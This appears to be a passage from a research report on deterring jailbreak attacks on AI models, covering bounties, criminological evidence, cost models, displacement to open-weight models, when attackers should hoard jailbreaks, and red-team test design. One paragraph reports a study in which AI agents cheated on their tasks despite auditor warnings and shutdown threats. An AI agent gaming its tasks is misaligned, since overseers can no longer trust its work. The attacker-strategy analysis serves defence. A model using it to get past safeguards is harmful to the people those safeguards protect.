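Providers already make such arrangements with selected testers, including the British researchers who developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Bug bounties let more people take part. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards*, a brief news summary, reports that Anthropic launched one for Fable 5 on HackerOne, a website where companies receive reports of security flaws. The bounty accompanied a scale that rates jailbreaks for cyber misuse from 0 to 4. If regulators adopted such a scale, they could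 respond to a minor jailbreak with something milder than a shutdown.

An independent researcher who has no agreement with the provider shows up in monitoring as a customer trying one forbidden request after another, and may have to explain the project in an appeal after being banned. Registering in advance would avoid this, but it lets the provider decide who may examine its product, and a provider might prefer friendly examiners.

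A record of reporting flaws doesn't prove good faith either. One extortionist in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted. A provider can learn more from whether someone reported a flaw promptly, used only their own accounts and left other people's data alone.

A safe harbour also binds only the company that offers it. It can't stop a prosecutor from bringing a case, or stop another provider from banning a researcher who was mistaken for an attacker, if that provider received the researcher's details before anyone corrected the mistake.

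## Judging whether the threat of punishment deters

Bans, police referrals and lawsuits deter only people who expect them and would change their plans to avoid them. For decades, criminologists have studied how offenders respond to threats of punishment, mostly in street crime. A few have also studied computer crime, which is closer to attacks on AI models.

### Certainty and severity

In *Deterrence*, a 2017 review of the research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes that the certainty of getting caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. The Italian philosopher Cesare Beccaria made a similar claim about the certainty of punishment more than 250 years earlier. Nagin limits his claim to getting caught because almost all the evidence for the effect of certainty concerns that step, rather than prosecution or conviction.

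Nagin considers five studies of imprisonment convincing. In one, a randomised trial, people who had not paid court-ordered fines were much more likely to pay when threatened with imminent jail, even for a short stay. Another examined California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction could mean 25 years or more in prison. People with two strikes had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with one.

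The other three found no deterrent effect. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, made no apparent difference. In Florida, offending hardly changed when people turned 18 and came under the harsher adult courts. In a national survey, young men who reached the adult age in their state raised their estimate of the risk of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes. Nagin infers that a short sentence deters if it is likely, while adding years to an already long one deters little more.

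The evidence on policing is more consistent. In September 1944, German occupation forces arrested the entire Danish police. Robberies then rose sharply, while fraud rose less. During terrorism alerts in Washington after 2001, police presence around the National Mall reportedly rose by half, and crime fell. In a randomised experiment, police roughly doubled their patrols at high-crime places, and calls reporting crime fell by 6% to 13%.

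Nagin thinks the police deter crime mainly as sentinels, whose visible presence discourages people from offending. He found little strong evidence that arresting people afterwards deters others, and doubts that better investigations raise the risk of arrest much. When a model provider blocks a request during an attack, the block resembles a patrol, while a ban weeks later resembles an investigation. A delayed ban hides how the attacker was detected, as described earlier, but if the comparison holds, it also deters less.

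These findings may not fully apply to attacks on AI models. People fear arrest partly because of how it affects their family, friends and job, which may explain why getting caught matters so much whatever the sentence. Someone who loses an anonymous account suffers none of that. Certain punishment also deters only if it is unpleasant. The people with unpaid fines faced jail, while a jailbreaker who is sure to lose an account that cost ten cents has little reason to stop.

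### Websites that sell attacks

A booter is a website that knocks other people's internet connections offline by flooding them with traffic, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Buying such an attack is illegal in most countries. Booter customers have much in common with hobbyist jailbreakers. Most have little technical skill, each attack costs them very little, and police tend to pursue the operators because they believe the customers are largely minors.

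In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues used decoy computers, which booter operators mistook for ones they could exploit, to count attacks. They estimated how many attacks to expect each week between June 2016 and April 2019, given the season and the upward trend, and looked for periods when the actual number was significantly lower. They found five and matched each to a publicised event.

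| Event | Fall in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| A court sentences a man linked to the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Courts sentence the authors of Mirai, a program for hijacking devices, and other events, autumn 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
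| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

The two longest effects followed actions that made booters harder to find or use. When the forum closed its booter section, nobody went to prison, so that was mostly deterrence by denial. The FBI's operation combined punishment with denial, because it also took seven booters offline at once. Sentences alone had no consistent effect. The five events don't include the 24-month sentence that a British court gave another booter operator in April 2017.

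Collier and colleagues are rightly cautious about cause and effect. They started from the drops and then looked for events, which makes it easy to credit the police with a fall that had another cause. During the 13 weeks after the forum closed its section, police in 13 countries also arrested 34 people over booter attacks in one week of December 2016. Punishment can also provoke attackers. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146% for four weeks, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

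The cheapest measure may have been advertising. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid Google to show people in the UK who searched for booters a warning that booter attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American ones grew faster than before. Collier and colleagues put the effect at seven or eight months, because growth resumed only some time after the campaign ended. In a later study, some of the same researchers put it at six months and the cost at a few thousand pounds. Attacks on France, Germany and several other countries also kept rising, at least until the Webstresser takedown. But the advertisements ran only in Britain, so something else happening there could have contributed.

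Collier and colleagues think many customers believed booting was harmless and practically legal, and that the advertisements corrected this belief before newcomers got involved. They don't regard this as deterrence in the classical sense, where people weigh a higher risk. A model provider could show similar advertisements to people who search for jailbreaks, but the message would be weaker because breaking a company's terms of use often isn't a crime in itself.

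### The larger takedowns of 2022 and 2023

Police tried again on a larger scale in December 2022, when the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those operating. American authorities charged six people, and British police arrested an 18-year-old. A second wave in May 2023 hit 11 booters, nine of them for the second time.

In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured the results with four sets of attack data and with records of visits to the seized sites.

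| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Typical (median) time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | 20–40% fewer | No clear effect |
| Duration | At most about 6 weeks | – |

Even six weeks may overstate the takedown's effect. Attacks often decline around Christmas, and two of the four datasets also showed a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. But the first wave did lasting damage to individual businesses. Nearly half of the seized booters never came back, and those that returned under new addresses had 80% to 90% fewer visitors. Attacks recovered anyway, probably because new booters opened or customers found other methods.

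Vu and colleagues also read over 1,700 posts on a hacking forum. Five years earlier, users had mostly discussed how little British police could do. By 2023 some were afraid of arrest, and far fewer claimed that booting was legal. The number of attacks still recovered within weeks. People who post about their fear may not be the ones who buy attacks, but the contrast is a reason not to judge deterrence by what a community says about it.

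The National Crime Agency also set up fake booters that showed a warning to anyone who registered. They attracted about 7,000 visits in two months, and interest faded after roughly a week. According to *Taking Down Booters*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post on the operation, the fake sites also served to make customers distrust the whole market, because any new booter could belong to the police. The same tactic could work against jailbreak sellers. A buyer who suspects that the seller is an investigator has to worry about being caught as well as wasting money, and the police don't need to identify any buyers in advance. The tactic would not affect attackers who find their own jailbreaks.

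### Warnings on computers under attack

Researchers have tested warnings in randomised experiments, which give better evidence of cause and effect than attack statistics do. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) let intruders break into computers set up only for this purpose. Some of the computers then displayed a banner stating that unauthorised use could lead to criminal penalties, that the system recorded all activity, and that the police might receive the evidence.

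The first experiment recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers, and the second recorded 3,768 on 502. In both, intruders who saw the banner were no more likely than others to leave immediately, and they came back just as often. But their visits were shorter. START, a research consortium that helped pay for the work, reports in its announcement *Study finds that warning banners deter hackers* that the banner raised the probability of ending a session sooner by more than 20%.

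Later experiments were less encouraging. In *The effect of a surveillance banner in an attacked computer system*, Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015) used a shorter message that mentioned only continuous surveillance of the system. Across 660 computers, the banner didn't significantly change whether intruders typed any commands on their first visit or whether they returned. Wilson and colleagues still saw "modest support" for deterrence, because the banner seemed to affect what some intruders did on later visits. In a third study, from 2017, a legal warning didn't stop intruders from looking through files or changing who could access them.

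CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews crime prevention programmes, rates the banners "Ineffective". That seems fair if the aim is to make intruders leave or stay away. Maimon and colleagues found that offenders carry on but change their behaviour to reduce their risk, which criminologists call restrictive deterrence.

A modest effect of this kind would help a model provider slightly. Suppose each jailbreak attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, and a warning persuades an attacker to stop after 160 attempts instead of 200. The attacker's chance of succeeding at least once then falls from 63% to 55%.

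The experiments may understate the effect of warnings on people, because intruders often use automatic tools to guess passwords, and a simple program that gets in won't read the banner. The experiments may also overstate the effect on the most dangerous attackers. Maimon expected the results to apply to most computers but not to government and financial networks, which attract more sophisticated hackers.

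### An expected penalty of $20,000

The cost model introduced earlier includes a term for punishment. In the invented example with $5 accounts, the attacker can expect 40 bans before the first success. If 1% of bans led to prosecution, and the attacker valued the penalty at $50,000, the expected penalty would be

*40 × 1% × $50,000 = $20,000*

The queries and accounts cost $215, so punishment makes up about 99% of the total cost. Each attempt has a 0.5% chance of succeeding and a 0.2% chance of ending in a prosecution, so an attacker who kept trying would have about a 29% chance of being prosecuted before the first success. Few people would accept that risk to get one answer from a chatbot.

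Changing either of the two invented numbers can make the deterrent disappear.

| Attacker | Chance of prosecution per ban | Penalty as the attacker values it | Expected penalty per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses their own name and lives within reach of the courts | 1% | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Hides well enough that police identify only one in 100 such people | 0.01% | $50,000 | $200 |
| Lives where no court will extradite them, and loses only the freedom to travel | 1% | $2,000 | $800 |
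| Works for a state that protects them | Almost zero | $50,000 | Almost nothing |
| Expects to die for a cause | 1% | $0 | $0 |

A referral to the police can still prevent an attack by the last of these attackers, but only if it leads to an arrest, because the threat of arrest doesn't deter them.

A 1% chance of prosecution is also unrealistic for banned accounts in general. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, and 1% of those would be 114,000 prosecutions in six months. If there were 100 prosecutions, the chance per ban would be less than one in 100,000, and the expected penalty in the example would fall to about $18. But 1% of the 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity over a year would be only about eight cases. So a provider might achieve a 1% rate for a small group of serious offenders, if it can identify them and the police can find them.

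Attackers who need many answers can also spread the risk across them. In the earlier example, an attacker who found a universal jailbreak and used it 1,000 times paid about 26 cents per answer. Adding the $20,000 raises this to about $20. That would deter someone who wants to write spam, but a criminal who expects to make thousands of dollars from the answers might still go ahead.

Even for someone within reach of the courts, $20,000 probably overstates the deterrent. The formula treats a 1% chance of losing $50,000 at each ban the same as a certain loss of $500, but Nagin's review suggests that the certain loss would deter more. Attackers also respond to the risk they perceive, which may differ a lot from the real one. Someone who has lost 40 accounts without hearing from the police has reason to believe they won't be prosecuted. If the true chance of prosecution is 1% per ban, about two-thirds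 of attackers will not have been prosecuted after 40 bans.

### The dispute over deterrence in cyberspace

Scholars of international security disagree about whether threats can deter states from attacking one another's computers. Nye (2017) blames some of the confusion on comparing cyberattacks to nuclear attacks, where a single failure of deterrence would be a catastrophe. He thinks cyberattacks are more like crime, which governments deter imperfectly, and that whether deterrence works depends on the attacker and the target.

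Nye also counts entanglement and norms as forms of deterrence. Entanglement means that an attack would hurt the attacker too because the two sides depend on each other, while norms deter attacks that would damage the attacker's reputation. Both depend less than punishment does on quickly proving who was responsible. An advertising agency that uses a model for its ordinary business has something to lose from a ban or public exposure, but the operators of a throwaway account usually don't.

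Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett took the opposite view in an article the same year, arguing that deterrence isn't a credible strategy for cyberspace. They wrote that states are in constant contact through their networks and can gain from small operations that never provoke serious retaliation. In their view, defenders who wait for threats to work will keep losing ground, so they should expect attacks every day and keep disrupting them.

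Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Deterrence has plainly failed to stop cyberattacks altogether. Whether it has prevented the worst attacks or reduced the total number is harder to judge, because nobody sees the attacks that people decided against. Nagin raises a similar problem with arrest statistics, which leave out the crimes people considered too risky to commit.

Covert distillation fits Fischerkeller and Harknett's description well, since the operators replaced banned accounts and the campaigns grew even after Anthropic publicly accused several developers. Nye's view seems more useful for individuals. A student who can be identified, needs to find a job and lives where the police can reach them may well respond to a threat that would not deter an intelligence service.

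### No direct test on people who attack models

No published study appears to have tested whether warnings, bans or prosecutions make people less likely to attack AI models. The available evidence is individual cases, such as the platform operator who returned within days of a ban. These cases show that punishment sometimes fails to deter, but not how often it works.

The cases that lead to arrest mostly concern something other than attacks on AI models. Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, reports that deputies arrested a woman in Florida after Anthropic told the police about a Claude conversation in which she allegedly threatened to shoot up a sheriff's office. Such news may make jailbreakers think providers are more likely to report them, but nobody has measured whether it does.

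*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested warnings on AI agents rather than on the people who use them. The agents had opportunities to cheat on their tasks, and some received a note that a human auditor reviewed every file change. Cheating fell overall, but by too little to meet the standard the researchers had set in advance. Most of the reduction came from one model, GPT-5.6, while DeepSeek and Qwen models didn't respond at all. A threat to shut the agent down had no effect. An attacker who leaves the work to an agent may therefore never see a warning that would have frightened them, and the agent may continue after reading it.

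A provider could run the missing experiment by randomly assigning accounts, at their first suspicious request, to receive either an ordinary refusal or a refusal with a warning, and then comparing how many forbidden requests each group sent later. Researchers have done something similar on a search engine for the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' identities. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking in a Large-Scale Dark Web CSAM Intervention* (2026) covers about three million warnings shown to people who searched for child sexual abuse material. On days when messages were chosen at random, every redesigned warning led more people to click through to sources of help than a neutral one did. The study did not measure whether anyone stopped offending.

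An experiment on jailbreakers would face a similar measurement problem. If someone responded to a warning by opening a new account, the old account's records would look the same as if they had given up. The provider would have to link accounts well enough to tell the two apart. Otherwise, warnings would appear to work best on the attackers who are best at hiding their new accounts.

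## Allowing for attackers who wait or switch to another model

An attacker who disappears from a provider's records may have given up, switched to another company's model, or saved a jailbreak to use on a better model later. The provider sees the same drop in attacks in each case, so it can't judge what raising the cost of attacks has achieved without knowing what else the attacker could do.

### The price of the next-best model

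Let *V* be what a success on a well-defended model is worth to an attacker, and *C* what it costs. On the best alternative, a success is worth *V₀* and costs *C₀*. The well-defended model remains the better target as long as its extra cost is smaller than its extra value:

*C − C₀ < V − V₀*

Suppose a fraudster can take $5,000 from victims with the better model, or $4,000 with an alternative that costs $100 to break. The fraudster will switch once breaking the better model costs more than $1,100. The switch reduces the victims' losses by a fifth, and raising the cost of breaking the better model any further doesn't reduce them more.

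Other models can be very cheap to attack. For chemical misuse, FAR.AI's cost estimates ranged from $102 for Grok 4.5 to more than $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker finds Grok's answers good enough, doubling the cost of attacking Anthropic's or OpenAI's model won't affect that attacker. Davies's expert team also found a gap between providers. He said in December 2025 that they needed about 30 minutes to break some providers' latest models and about five hours for others.

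Criminologists use the term displacement for crime that moves instead of stopping, and it is the standard objection to measures such as locks and cameras that make particular crimes harder. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures, with 574 observations of changes in crime in other places or of other kinds. They found displacement in 26% of the observations and a fall in crime beyond the target in 27%. These are percentages of observations, so they don't show how much crime moved. Where crime did move to other places, it tended to rise there by less than it fell at the target. A later review, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, covered 43 studies of medium-sized and large areas and also found displacement uncommon.

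Jailbreakers probably move more readily than burglars, because opening another website is easier than getting to know a new neighbourhood. The booter takedowns described earlier are a closer comparison. The number of attacks recovered within weeks, even though many of the seized sites never came back. But some hobbyists and opportunists will surely lose interest. If, for example, a provider stops 1,000 attackers, and 60% of them try another model and 80% of those succeed, it has still prevented 520 successes. Nobody seems to have measured either percentage for jailbreaks.

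### Open-weight models as the alternative

Developers train many open-weight models to refuse forbidden requests, but anyone with the files can remove that training. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and puts the cost of removing its safeguards at about $1,200. Spread over 1,000 answers, that is $1.20 each, compared with at least $14 for a jailbreak that costs $14,200 to find. The provider can never patch the altered copy, and anyone who has it can share it. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted over 6,500 models labelled as having their safeguards removed.

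How good a substitute these models are depends on how far they trail the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, did about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a longer simulated attack, it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that GLM-5.3 trailed by six to seven months on cyber skills (*Open-weight models*). Across all subjects, the group found an average lag of four months between January and May. These figures may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months when the test questions were public, but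 eight to ten months when they were private.

For some attacks the gap has nearly closed. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it considered the model too dangerous. About five months later, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. In a second test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of tasks, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview. Both differences are small enough to be chance. Epoch AI also reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Someone who wants that kind of exploit has little reason to jailbreak a closed model.

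A guarded model is still worth attacking for longer and harder projects. In AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Good safeguards on those models therefore keep the models' extra abilities from attackers for perhaps half a year, until an open-weight model catches up. AISI treats this interval as time for defenders to prepare, for example by fixing the flaws that closed models find.

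### Who chooses unguarded models

Criminals can choose from AI services without safeguards. Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* describes Luciferus, an uncensored AI service advertised underground. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, reports that the seller of Luciferus offers it by subscription as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT and Claude. An advertisement shows that a seller expects customers, but not how many there are or whether they are satisfied. The 6,500 altered models on Hugging Face are similarly weak evidence of crime, because researchers and novelists use such models too.

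Lower prices may lead some attackers to switch models, but not those using stolen API keys, who don't pay for usage. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, tasks that both models solved every time cost $6.12 each with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Opus 4.6. In a similar comparison, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

Much of what attackers have done suggests that they still want the guarded models. The operator who gave biologists access to Claude rebuilt the platform after a ban instead of moving everyone to an open-weight model. The developer of the surveillance system in Mali, however, used Claude to build it but ran the finished product on a different, local model. There is even less evidence about terrorists. The Las Vegas bomber asked ordinary ChatGPT his questions, and he may have chosen it because he knew it. No public case seems to show a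 terrorist switching to an open-weight model after a refusal, though an attacker who did so would leave no record of the new model's use with any provider.

### Competition between strict and lax providers

Honest customers can also switch providers to avoid identity checks, mistaken refusals or stored logs. The number of customers strict providers lose this way is unknown, and these customers would be hard to distinguish from those who left for a lower price.

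Providers have little incentive to run strict checks, even if the losses are modest. Suppose the checks cost a provider $20 million a year in lost sales and would prevent $100 million of harm if attackers couldn't go elsewhere. If 70% of that harm moves to a lax competitor, the checks still prevent $30 million of harm to victims. But the provider counts only its own $20 million in lost sales, much of which the competitor gains. The competitor also gets the attackers, their stolen cards and the risk of lawsuits, which should limit how lax it wants to be.

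A shared minimum standard would help because attackers pay the price of the cheapest model that meets their needs. If every provider had to make a chemical jailbreak cost at least $5,000, the lowest price in FAR.AI's comparison would rise from $102 to $5,000. A hundredfold increase at Anthropic alone would leave the lowest price at $102. But if an altered GLM-5.3 meets the attacker's needs, the standard would raise the attacker's price only to about $1,200, and that price would fall close to zero once someone shared the altered copy.

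A standard that leaves out open-weight models therefore works mainly for tasks those models can't yet do. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August that the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't cover open ones so far. Any check on an open-weight model would have to come before its release, because nobody can recall the files afterwards. Stopping a release also keeps the model from defenders, such as Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

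### Saving a jailbreak for a better model

Other attackers may stay with the same provider but wait. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the provider to find and block, and next year's model will be more useful to anyone who can still break it. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay from July 2026, sets out a simple model of this choice.

Suppose that an unused jailbreak has a half-life of *h* months, so that its chance of still working halves every *h* months. After a delay of *t* months that chance is *2^(−t/h)*. Model capability doubles every *T* months, and each doubling adds as much value as using the jailbreak today would bring. If using it today is worth 1, a jailbreak that still works after *t* months is worth *1 + t/T*. The expected value of waiting is

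*U(t) = 2^(−t/h) × (1 + t/T)*

Waiting slightly longer increases the value of a working jailbreak at a proportional rate of *1/(T + t)* per month. Meanwhile its chance of still working falls at a proportional rate of *ln 2/h*, where ln 2 is about 0.69. The attacker should wait until these two rates are equal, which gives a best delay of

*t = h/ln 2 − T*

If this is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak at once.

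The essay used 4.3 months for *T*, from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long tasks take human experts and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It updated its measurements in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the new doubling time as roughly 3.6 months.

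| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay if *T* = 4.3 months | Best delay if *T* = 3.6 months | Expected value at the best delay if *T* = 3.6 (use today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | About a day | 3 weeks | 1.02 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 5.1 months | 1.34 |
| 12 months | 13.0 months | 13.7 months | 2.18 |
| 5 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 9.2 |

The update changes each delay by at most three weeks, so the half-life matters far more than the exact doubling time. With a three-month half-life, even the best delay adds only 2% to the expected value, and few attackers would bother to wait. With a 12-month half-life, the best delay more than doubles the expected value, but the jailbreak has a 55% chance of failing before the attacker uses it, so a risk-averse attacker would wait less.

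The doubling time seems fairly solid as a measure of benchmark performance. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. It is less clear whether it is the right measure for misuse. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking tasks since 2024. At that rate, an attacker should immediately use any jailbreak with a half-life below about four months. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show slower progress on real work. If *T* were 12 months, an attacker whose jailbreak had a 12-month half-life would wait only 5.3 months.

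### Value, impatience and secrecy

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that value rises in a straight line. If value doubled along with capability, an attacker whose jailbreak had a half-life longer than *T* would always gain by waiting longer, and one whose jailbreak had a shorter half-life should use it immediately. Some projects have no value until a model is good enough to finish them. If that model is 12 months away and the jailbreak's half-life is three months, the attacker still has to wait, and the jailbreak will have only a one in 16 chance of still working by then.

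Attackers who could use an open-weight model have less reason to wait, because open-weight models improve too. For these attackers, the gain from a jailbreak is only the extra value the guarded model offers. If the value of both models rises linearly, a constant lag in months soon becomes a constant difference in value. With a lag of 6.5 months and *T* at 3.6, the difference stops growing after about three months, while the jailbreak's chance of survival continues to fall. The best delay for a jailbreak with a 12-month half-life then drops from 13.7 months to about three.

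Criminals may also need money now. Suppose a gang values $50 today as much as $100 in three months. For this gang, the value of a future payment halves with every three months of delay, on top of the 12-month half-life of its jailbreak. The two decay rates add, so the expected value of a given sum falls with a half-life of 2.4 months, and the gang should attack at once. An intelligence agency with a secure budget can wait.

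The essay's model treats use as a single event, but an attacker could use a jailbreak a little now and more later. If light use hardly raises the risk of discovery, the attacker has no reason to leave the jailbreak unused. An attacker who plans to use it later will also find it difficult to keep it completely secret, because they have to test it now and then to find out whether it still works, and each test goes through the provider's computers.

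Other people may find the same jailbreak. If three groups have it, and each alone would expose it at a rate that gives it a 12-month half-life, its half-life falls to four months and the best delay is about two months. A group that suspects it has rivals therefore has reason to act before they do.

### Secret software flaws as a comparison

Intelligence agencies and criminals have long stockpiled software flaws unknown to the software's makers. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated that such a flaw typically survives for about five years before someone discovers and discloses it. If jailbreaks lasted as long, an attacker following the simple model would hold them for almost seven years.

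Jailbreaks probably don't last nearly as long as software flaws. A flaw can stay in the same code for years, whereas providers replace their models every few months and adjust the classifiers in between. Davies reported that the time his team needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, so many of the quick methods must have stopped working. Panfilov and colleagues found that attacks fail more often once the target is more capable than the attacker, so a jailbreak saved for a more capable model is less likely to work. But how long jailbreaks last probably varies between fields, since Grok 4.5 was harder to break than Grok 4.3 only in biology.

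The five-year figure may be out of date for software too. Margin Research's *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026) argues that a flaw found with AI is much more likely to become worthless before its buyer can use it, or to turn up in a rival's collection. AI tools that search for jailbreaks could create the same risks for stockpiled jailbreaks.

### How patching shortens the half-life

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much a provider can learn from a single successful attack. For each of several kinds of jailbreak, they had a language model write about 1,000 imitations of one example. They then used the imitations, together with harmless requests, to retrain the classifier that screened incoming requests. On average across three target models, the success rate fell more than 240-fold for new attacks of the same kinds and more than 15-fold for altered versions.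 The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

Suppose a jailbreak works on 75% of requests and each attempt costs five cents, so an answer costs 6.7 cents on average. Cutting the success rate 15-fold, to 5%, raises the cost to $1 per answer. Cutting it 240-fold raises the cost to $16. These are still small sums, but in the 240-fold case the attacker needs an average of 320 attempts per answer. If each attempt carries a 20% risk of a ban, the attacker loses an average of 64 accounts per answer.

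The experiment used models from 2024 and assumed that the provider could recognise harmful answers after sending them. An unused jailbreak produces no such answers, so fast patching can block it only after someone else uses or reports something similar. This makes protection against altered versions especially valuable. Bug bounties can bring in such reports, but an attacker may expect to earn more by waiting. In the example with a 12-month half-life, an attacker who could make $10,000 today expects about $21,800 by waiting, so a $15,000 bounty would pay more than attacking today but less than the attacker expects from waiting.

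Providers rarely disclose how fast they patch. The 19 days that Claude Fable 5 was unavailable are a poor guide to patching speed, because part of that time was spent dealing with the government. FAR.AI found that old attack ideas often still worked in a new form. This suggests that an attack's exact wording may have a half-life of days or weeks once it is in use, while the idea behind it lasts much longer. A patient attacker would therefore do better to save ideas than exact wordings.

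### What a provider can't see

If attackers hoard jailbreaks, the attacks a provider sees are a poor guide to what the attackers could do. Suppose they find ten new jailbreaks a month, each with a 12-month half-life, and hold each for the best delay of 13.7 months. Eventually, they use between four and five working jailbreaks a month and have about 95 more in reserve. If the half-life is three months, the best delay is shorter, and they use between eight and nine a month and have about seven in reserve. So a provider that shortens the half-life by patching well could see more attacks at first, because attackers have less reason to save what they find.

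There is no direct evidence of such stockpiles. According to the essay, some well-funded groups are reasonably likely to have them, and people with the skills to build strong jailbreaks may not have started because current models aren't useful enough to them. These people have no jailbreaks for a provider to find, but they could start attacking soon after the release of a model that is useful enough.

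## Testing the whole defence and deciding whether it is enough

The attacks a provider sees may not show what attackers could do, so providers also hire people, known as a red team, to attack their models. The red team's results depend a good deal on whether its accounts are exempt from bans, as AISI's were when it developed its automated attack.

### What a test without bans leaves out

A test on exempt accounts measures *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and therefore what an attacker would spend on queries. It doesn't measure how many accounts the attacker would lose or whether anyone would call the police.

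Tests that leave out account bans understate a real attacker's difficulties most when they involve many attempts. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of automated attempts on three Claude models, covering 7,826 harmful aims. If one attempt in five led to a ban, even 200,000 attempts would use up 40,000 accounts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes an internal test in which an attacking model gets up to 400 calls, learns whenever a safeguard blocks it, and can rewind the conversation to try something else. At the same ban rate, a real attacker would lose about 80 accounts over 400 calls.

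Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* that testers who keep losing accounts to bans spend less time looking for jailbreaks, which makes the results more erratic. They propose a main evaluation in which the provider bans nobody, but tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores for each of those bans. A separate team tries to get past the identity checks to find out how much time each ban should add. Experts then adjust for illegal methods that testers can't use.

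Separate tests can miss ways in which the safeguards depend on each other. A rate limit, for example, gives slow reviewers more time to notice an attack. A provider could check for this with a smaller test in which everything is switched on:

1. Each tester gets a sum of money and signs up like any other customer.
2. The usual limits, classifiers and reviewers operate. The reviewers don't know about the test, but someone outside their team keeps a list of the testers' accounts so that nobody refers them to the police.
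3. After a ban, the tester has to pay for a new account out of the same money.
4. A tester stops after succeeding, running out of money or reaching the deadline.
5. The provider records every attempt, flag, ban and payment, including those of testers who failed.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) lists ways to test safeguards, including exercises between a red team and a defending "blue team", bug bounties, and access for outside researchers.

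### Who attacks, and with what

In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue that red teams should prioritise realistic threats and test against clear product safety rules. The choice of testers then depends on which attackers the provider worries about.

Clymer and colleagues focus on novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Their hypothetical developer hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards and runs a public bug bounty to get a wider range of methods. The testers know at least as much about the safeguards as a novice would, and can use whatever a novice could, including other AI models and jailbreaks sold on black markets.

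The contractors earn a wage plus a bonus for getting past the safeguards, and the developer drops those who do much worse than the rest. None of them owns shares in the developer, because a tester who would profit from the model's release has a reason not to find anything. Testing continues for months after the release, when many more people are looking for jailbreaks and may publish them.

Tests by skilled contractors probably overstate what a novice could do, which is the safer error, but they may well understate what an intelligence agency could do. If the contractors fail to break the defence, that is weak evidence that a state would fail too. This gap matters because Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

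### What counts as success

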